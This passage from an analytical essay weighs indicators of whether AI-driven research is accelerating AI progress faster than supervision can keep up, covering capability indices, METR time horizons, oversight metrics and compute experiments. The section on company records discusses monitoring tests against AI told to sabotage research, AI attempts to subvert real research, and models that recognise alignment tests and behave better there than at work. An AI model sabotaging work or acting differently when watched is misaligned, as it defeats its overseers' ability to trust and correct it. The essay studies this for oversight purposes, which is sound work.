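Waiting a few years to see what happens could also mislead people, because several uneventful years would be only moderate evidence against an eventual explosion. Li and colleagues consider an illustrative range for *r* based on one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, 0.727 to 2.094. This gives a 74% probability that *r* is above 1. Even if it is, there is a 15% chance that growth takes more than five years to run away after full automation, and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten.

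### Seven indicators

Nobody has the count that the detection test requires, but several available measurements are relevant to the same question. The first five in this table mainly concern whether progress accelerates, while the last two are more informative about whether supervision can keep up.

| Indicator | If progress is compressed | If growth is gradual and supervised | Latest value | Main confounder |
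|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of capability indices | Rises repeatedly | Settles at one level or falls back | Epoch AI's index: 14 points a year; Anthropic's own: 1.9 times its earlier slope | Unreleased models and different mixes of skills |
| Doubling time of METR's time horizon | Shrinks from months towards weeks | Stays at several months or lengthens | 89 days in January 2026; about 4 months in some later readings | Too few hard tasks for leading models |
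| Acceleration due to AI | Grows with each generation | Levels off | About 1.7-fold at Anthropic | Secret evidence and no comparison company |
| Progress at fixed compute | Speeds up | Slows as ideas run out | No controlled measurement at the frontier | Some methods pay off only in large runs |
| Human interventions per research task | Fall towards zero, even on long projects | Remain common where judgement matters | At least one in over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks | Better agents get harder work |
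| Interval between model generations | Shrinks while each still brings a large gain | Leaves time to test and correct each model | One to two months between Anthropic's latest internal models | A generation has no fixed size |
| Response time to incidents | Spans more and more capability doublings | Falls at least as fast as the doubling time | 142 days at OpenAI, a little over one four-month doubling | Undiscovered incidents are missing |

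Capability indices can show that progress has accelerated without showing that it will keep accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares how well straight lines and accelerating curves predict held-out data. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of an acceleration, which was apparently caused by reasoning models. One new training method can produce that pattern, so a second acceleration would be much more informative than more evidence of the first.

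The two main indices may also differ in what they cover. Todd guesses that Anthropic's contains more programming and agent tasks, while gains at the top of Epoch AI's come more from mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because programming and agent skills matter more for AI research. But a rise confined to Anthropic's index might show only that AI is improving quickly at work that suits it.

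The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that the slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of developers' compute, because developers can rapidly multiply the compute they use for a training method only while it is a small share of the total. If time horizons are still growing tenfold a year at the end of 2027, this explanation of the recent pace will look much weaker, though AI-driven research won't be the only remaining explanation.

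Attributing an acceleration to AI is harder than measuring it. METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but would not explain how long it has lasted. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that METR considers the 80% uncertain, and that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the essential stages of training entirely on its own. The first such contribution would be stronger evidence than another rise in the amount of code AI writes.

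Staff surveys are a poor substitute. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, yet the models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Part of the difference may come from low-value tasks that people would otherwise have skipped, so METR distinguishes between gains on the tasks people used to do, gains on the tasks they do now, and gains in the value of their work.

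Public discoveries offer a check that doesn't depend on company surveys. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for changes in the pace of discovery in public records. Discoveries of security flaws had accelerated sharply by August, and mathematical results somewhat. Optimisations, such as faster algorithms, are the closest of the three to AI research, and they showed no dramatic acceleration. But companies may not publish their best optimisations, so the public record could show no acceleration even during a burst.

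The nearest public measure of progress at fixed compute is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. METR has classified which improvements came from people and which from AI agents. A contest like this could show that AI is speeding up algorithmic research, but not whether AI's discoveries would help a model thousands of times larger.

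The intervals between Anthropic's models are short enough to matter for supervision. The company finished training three internal models in July, August to September, and September to October. At that rate, two to four more models could appear while a fault that took 142 days to correct was being fixed. This is less alarming if each new model is a modest revision of the last, since the same correction may still work. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before a frontier model can help improve its successors will also set a minimum length for part of each interval.

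### What companies could record

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, many of them about supervision. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI can widen the gap by producing more work than people can check, or narrow it by doing some of the checking. The metrics fall into four groups:

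- Experiments would measure how well AI does research tasks, alone and compared with people and mixed teams, and how much less compute developers need each year for the same performance. Others would test models for misbehaviour, and test whether a company's monitoring catches an AI that researchers have told to sabotage its work.
- Surveys would ask staff how useful AI is for each kind of work, and how far it influences major decisions such as whether to start a training run.
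- Operational records would show how researchers divide their time, how often AI's work contains defects at each level of human checking, and how often AI systems try to subvert real research.
- Organisational records would cover the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, the uses of compute, compute's share of research spending, and the actions AI may take without a person's approval.

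The share of AI-written code changes that programmers later reversed stayed flat as the volume doubled, which could mean either that reviewers kept up or that more defects went unnoticed. The defect records could show which happened. Suppose a company thoroughly checks a random sample of AI-written code after normal review. If it finds serious defects in 2% of the sample before the volume doubles and 6% afterwards, reviewers are letting more through. If the figure stays at 2%, supervision has probably kept up, at least for the kinds of defect a thorough check can find.

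Some metrics need to be read together. A falling number of researchers may mean that AI is replacing them, but it also leaves fewer people to supervise the AI. More use of AI in major decisions would be worrying if defects were rising at the same time. Compute's share of spending could rise because AI is doing more of the research, or because the company is training larger models.

Tests of monitoring are imperfect because an AI instructed to sabotage research may behave differently from one that chooses to. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In November, METR published a study in which AI investigators examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. A model might then behave better in an alignment test than at work, and a company could mistake this for progress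 in supervision.

Companies could fairly easily list the permissions they give AI and survey their staff, while tracking defects would take the most work. Outsiders can already estimate the number of researchers and some uses of compute. For more sensitive figures, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined across the industry so that no company reveals its own position.

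### Experiments with controlled compute

The randomised compute budgets that Ho and Whitfill propose would show what the same researchers would have achieved with fewer chips, which company records cannot show. The important quantity is how progress changes as labour becomes plentiful relative to compute. Experimenters could raise the ratio of labour to compute by cutting a team's compute or giving it more AI agents.

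In this illustration, labour and experimental compute count equally at the start, and doubling both makes research twice as fast. Compute then stays fixed while labour rises.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.83 | 2.8-fold | 10-fold |
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | 330-fold |

The three possibilities are close enough at ten times the labour that a small, noisy experiment might not separate them, but they are very far apart at a thousand times. No company could hire that many extra people for an experiment, but it could assign that many AI agents. The decisive comparison is therefore becoming more practical as AI does more of the research.

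Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's recent speed-up, which roughly doubled its speed without hitting a compute bottleneck, rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, such as the one in the first row of the table. The speed-up does not rule out a bottleneck that takes hold later, as in the second row. He concludes that METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research fully, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

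An experiment on small models would miss algorithms that, like the transformer, help mainly in large training runs, and Davidson notes that progress might be much slower without new algorithms of this kind. Ho and Whitfill's proposed test of whether small-run methods still work in large runs addresses this. If most do, a large AI workforce can test ideas with little compute. Otherwise, researchers need a nearly full-sized run for each serious idea, and the supply of chips limits how fast they progress. Ho and Whitfill also propose comparing the contributions of data and algorithms. If much of the progress came from data bought from human experts, for example, that would be evidence against a software-driven explosion unless AI could supply equally useful data itself.

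### Data that only companies hold

Outsiders can see release dates, public benchmark scores, prices and some incidents. Only the companies have complete records of their unreleased models, their failed and successful experiments, and how they divide compute between testing ideas and running AI systems that do research. They also hold the logs of what agents did and when people intervened. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new systems internally first, so much of AI research could become automated without anyone outside noticing.

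METR's assessment of Anthropic shows both the value of access and its limits. Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed staff and saw internal test scores, including those of unreleased models, and information about how Anthropic trains its AI. But METR reports that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers know which conclusions depend on secret evidence, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of it.

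Publishing every detail of how AI speeds up research could help rivals do the same, which might hasten the burst people are trying to detect. Confidential reports to a government or an independent auditor would avoid much of this problem.

Companies also decide when their own thresholds apply, and others can disagree even when the definition is fairly precise. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions of Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the difference must plausibly come from AI rather than more compute or other inputs. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has.

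METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses a higher threshold, a threefold acceleration in the growth of "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) over a two-year period. Some forecasters still seemed to interpret the question differently than intended. A two-year window reduces the risk of mistaking one good model for a trend, but it delays detection by longer than the whole burst lasts in the growth models' fast case.

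### Findings that would count against each side

Repeating METR's assessment in the spring of 2027 could be especially informative. In the growth models' fast case, once progress has doubled in speed, it reaches about three times the original rate within three months and more than five times within six. If the models Anthropic trains after October 2026 still improve at about twice the original rate, that version of the fast case is wrong. METR's uncertainty range for the present rate is 1.5 to 2.8 times the original, so a new estimate could distinguish a twofold acceleration from a fivefold one if it is about as precise and covers only the newer models.

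The absence of a speedup in AI progress would count more heavily against compression if AI's role in research had kept growing. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work in August. If it led 60% by the spring and the models were improving no faster, the additional AI research would have had little effect on the pace. Controlled experiments in which a thousandfold increase in agents barely sped up research would also be evidence against compression. So would success rates that stopped improving wherever researchers had to choose what to study.

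A second rise in the rate of progress without a matching increase in compute would cast serious doubt on the expectation of steady growth, particularly if it happened at more than one company. So would progress that accelerated on a fixed number of chips as AI replaced more of the human work. In that case, people who expect slow diffusion could still be right about the economy, but not about the laboratories.

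Supervision should be tested separately from the pace of progress, because faster progress would not show that supervision had failed. If progress doubled in speed while companies caught the same share of deliberately planted faults and corrected new problems twice as fast, that would be evidence against the view that speed alone defeats supervision. If capability kept growing at its present rate but the share of planted faults that companies caught fell from 90% to 60%, it would be wrong to be reassured by the steady pace.

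Deliberate slowdowns make all these comparisons harder. Anthropic has delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, which could flatten the company's capability curve in the spring whether or not AI can speed research up further. Analysts would need to know how long each pause lasted and what work continued during it. If researchers and their agents spent the six weeks finding better algorithms, the first model trained afterwards could make an unusually large jump, so subtracting the six weeks from the calendar would not be enough.
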